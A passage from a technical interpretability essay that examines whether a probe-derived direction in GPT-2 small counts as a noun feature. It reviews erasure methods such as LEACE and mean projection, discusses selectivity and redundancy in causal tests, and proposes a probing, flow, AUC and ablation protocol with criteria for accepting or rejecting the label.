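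*LEACE* (2023) achieves the same result with the smallest possible average change to the activations. With two classes, its formula becomes

x′ = x − δ · w·(x − m) / (w·δ),

where w is the ideal probe and m is the mean activation. It measures the noun signal with the tilted probe and subtracts it along the difference of means. The researchers used LEACE to erase part-of-speech information from Pythia and LLaMA models, after fitting it on about 4 million automatically tagged tokens.

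The removal method greatly affects the result. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares methods on BERT. In one comparison, BERT predicted 57.0% of words correctly before any removal. Repeatedly projecting out probe directions to remove a linguistic property cut accuracy to 17.0%, but doing the same with random directions cut it to 9.2%, so the drop can't be attributed to the property. Accuracy was 44.6% after projecting out differences of means and 48.2% after LEACE, while the random versions of both methods left it above 56%.

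Complete erasure also removes information correlated with being a noun, such as the trace of a determiner. A large effect would therefore show that GPT-2 uses something that distinguishes nouns, but not that it uses the abstract-noun direction.

We also need to check that the change is specific. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar et al., 2026) scores an intervention on completeness (the intended property changes) and selectivity (unrelated properties don't). Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" in a different sense. For example, turning a singular subject into a plural one should change the next verb from "is" to "are" without changing what the model represents about other nouns in the sentence.

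It is hard to intervene on a feature and change only the intended behavior. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) removed SAE latents associated with ungrammatical sentences from several models, including GPT-2. This usually made the ungrammatical sentences more likely, as intended, but it often affected grammatical sentences about as much. Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only one met all three of the study's criteria, and only in GPT-2.

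### What if removing the direction changes nothing?

A noun feature could be real even if removing it hardly changes GPT-2's predictions. The network might hold a second copy, or later layers might rebuild the signal from the surrounding words. The test might also use predictions that don't depend on the feature. For example, after "her morning run", GPT-2 could predict "was" from an association with "morning run" without using general information about nouns.

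We can test for redundancy by comparing the effect of projecting out one direction with the effect of erasing all linear information about nouns. If only the full erasure has an effect, there was probably a copy of the information outside that direction. Even complete linear erasure can be inconclusive. In one of Jiang's runs, removing 23 directions reduced the accuracy of new probes to 51.4%, where chance is 50%, but the network still solved the parity task with no loss of accuracy. The network may have stored parity nonlinearly at that layer, or not needed it there.

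This defence of the label has limits, because under the strict definition of a feature, the network has to use the property. If erasing noun information at many tokens in varied text never affected any prediction that should depend on it, we could say that the activations contain information about nouns, but we would have no reason to call that information a feature. A failed removal test on a single task is much weaker evidence against the label.

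Positive results can mislead too. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which an intervention changed the output as if a feature had changed, but did so through a normally dormant pathway. Moving a component only between values it takes in ordinary text helps avoid this.

### A protocol for the noun direction

The following is a proposed study, which no one has reported running. It uses the activations going into the layer-6 MLP of GPT-2 small without LayerNorm.

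1. **Prepare the text.** Take two corpora with marked parts of speech, such as web text and fiction. Hold back whole words as well as sentences, so that the test includes nouns the probes have never seen. Note which tokens follow a determiner, and which nouns are concrete, abstract or proper.
2. **Train the probes.** Train noun, verb, adjective and sentiment probes with ten random seeds, each on a different sample of text. Do the same with Hewitt and Liang's random word labels, and with noun labels shuffled separately among tokens that do and don't follow a determiner. Test the noun probes on the other corpus and break down their scores into SAE latents.
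3. **Flow them.** For each probe, start one flow from w, one from the difference of means and one from Σw, the covariance correction described earlier. Also flow 1,000 random directions to estimate how large each basin is.
4. **Measure before and after.** Record the cosine between each start and end point, and between each end point and the top principal components. Use the component along each vector to rank held-back tokens, and compute the AUC for nouns, verbs, adjectives and all content words.
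5. **Test ambiguous words.** Compare words such as "run" and "light" in noun and verb contexts.
6. **Change the activations.** Remove the direction, or swap its component between contexts, and measure GPT-2's grammatical predictions.

Ten noun probes cover only one concept, and comparing them with verb, adjective and sentiment probes isn't enough to show that the end point is specific to nouns. If a quarter of all probes end at the abstract-noun maximum, those three would all end elsewhere 42% of the time by chance. Probes for 20 unrelated labels, such as past tense and French text, would all end elsewhere only 0.3% of the time.

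The difference of means and the top principal components should also go through steps 4 to 6. If any of them matches the flowed direction's results, the flow wasn't needed.

The context that shows an ambiguous word's part of speech has to come before the word, because GPT-2's activation at a token doesn't depend on later tokens. Its activation for "light" is identical in "the light faded" and "the light coat". Pairs such as "the morning light" and "they will light", or "her morning run" and "they will run", establish the part of speech beforehand and have no determiner directly before the word. A couple of hundred such words would be enough for a useful AUC. A direction that depends only on the word's identity would score about 0.5. Adjectives directly after a determiner, as in "the old house", would separately test whether the direction responds to the determiner.

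In step 6, let S be the log probability of continuations that suit a noun, such as "was" and "of", minus the log probability of continuations that suit a verb, such as "the" and "them". The verbs should be ones that can take an object. Suppose S averages 2 in the noun contexts and −1 in the verb contexts, a gap of 3. If removing the direction at the ambiguous word reduces the gap to 1.2, the direction accounts for 60% of GPT-2's distinction between the two uses. Removing random directions with similar variance should reduce the gap far less. The removal should apply only at the ambiguous word, because the maximum lies almost opposite "the" and removing the direction everywhere would also disrupt predictions after "the".

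The swap is a gentler change. It gives "run" in "they will run" the component that it has in "her morning run":

x′ = x + (v·x_noun − v·x_verb) v

If v is a noun feature, continuations that suit a noun should become more likely. Predictions that have little to do with part of speech, such as the topic of the next few words, should barely change. Training a new noun probe after each removal would show whether the information is still there.

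| Measurement | Supports "noun feature" | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on held-back words | High for concrete, abstract and proper nouns alike | Near 0.5, high only for abstract nouns, or higher for content words than for nouns |
| Ambiguous words | Higher in noun contexts, with or without a determiner | The same in both contexts, or dependent mainly on a determiner |
| Removal and swapping | Predictions change in the expected way, much more than with random directions | Only unrelated predictions change, or random directions do as much |

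The experimenter should set the thresholds before running the tests. A direction that gives an ambiguous word like "run" the same component as a noun and as a verb doesn't represent being a noun, however well it sorts ordinary text, so I would reject the label on that result alone. An AUC that is high only for abstract nouns would refute "noun feature" but support the post's narrower label. If the direction passes the first two tests and removing it has no effect, it represents nouns in the sense that it tracks them reliably, but the tests haven't shown that the model uses it.

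The end points show separately whether the flow identified what the probe was detecting. Even if the maximum passes every test in the table, a noun probe reaching it is evidence about the probe only if noun probes reach it more often than verb probes and random directions do.
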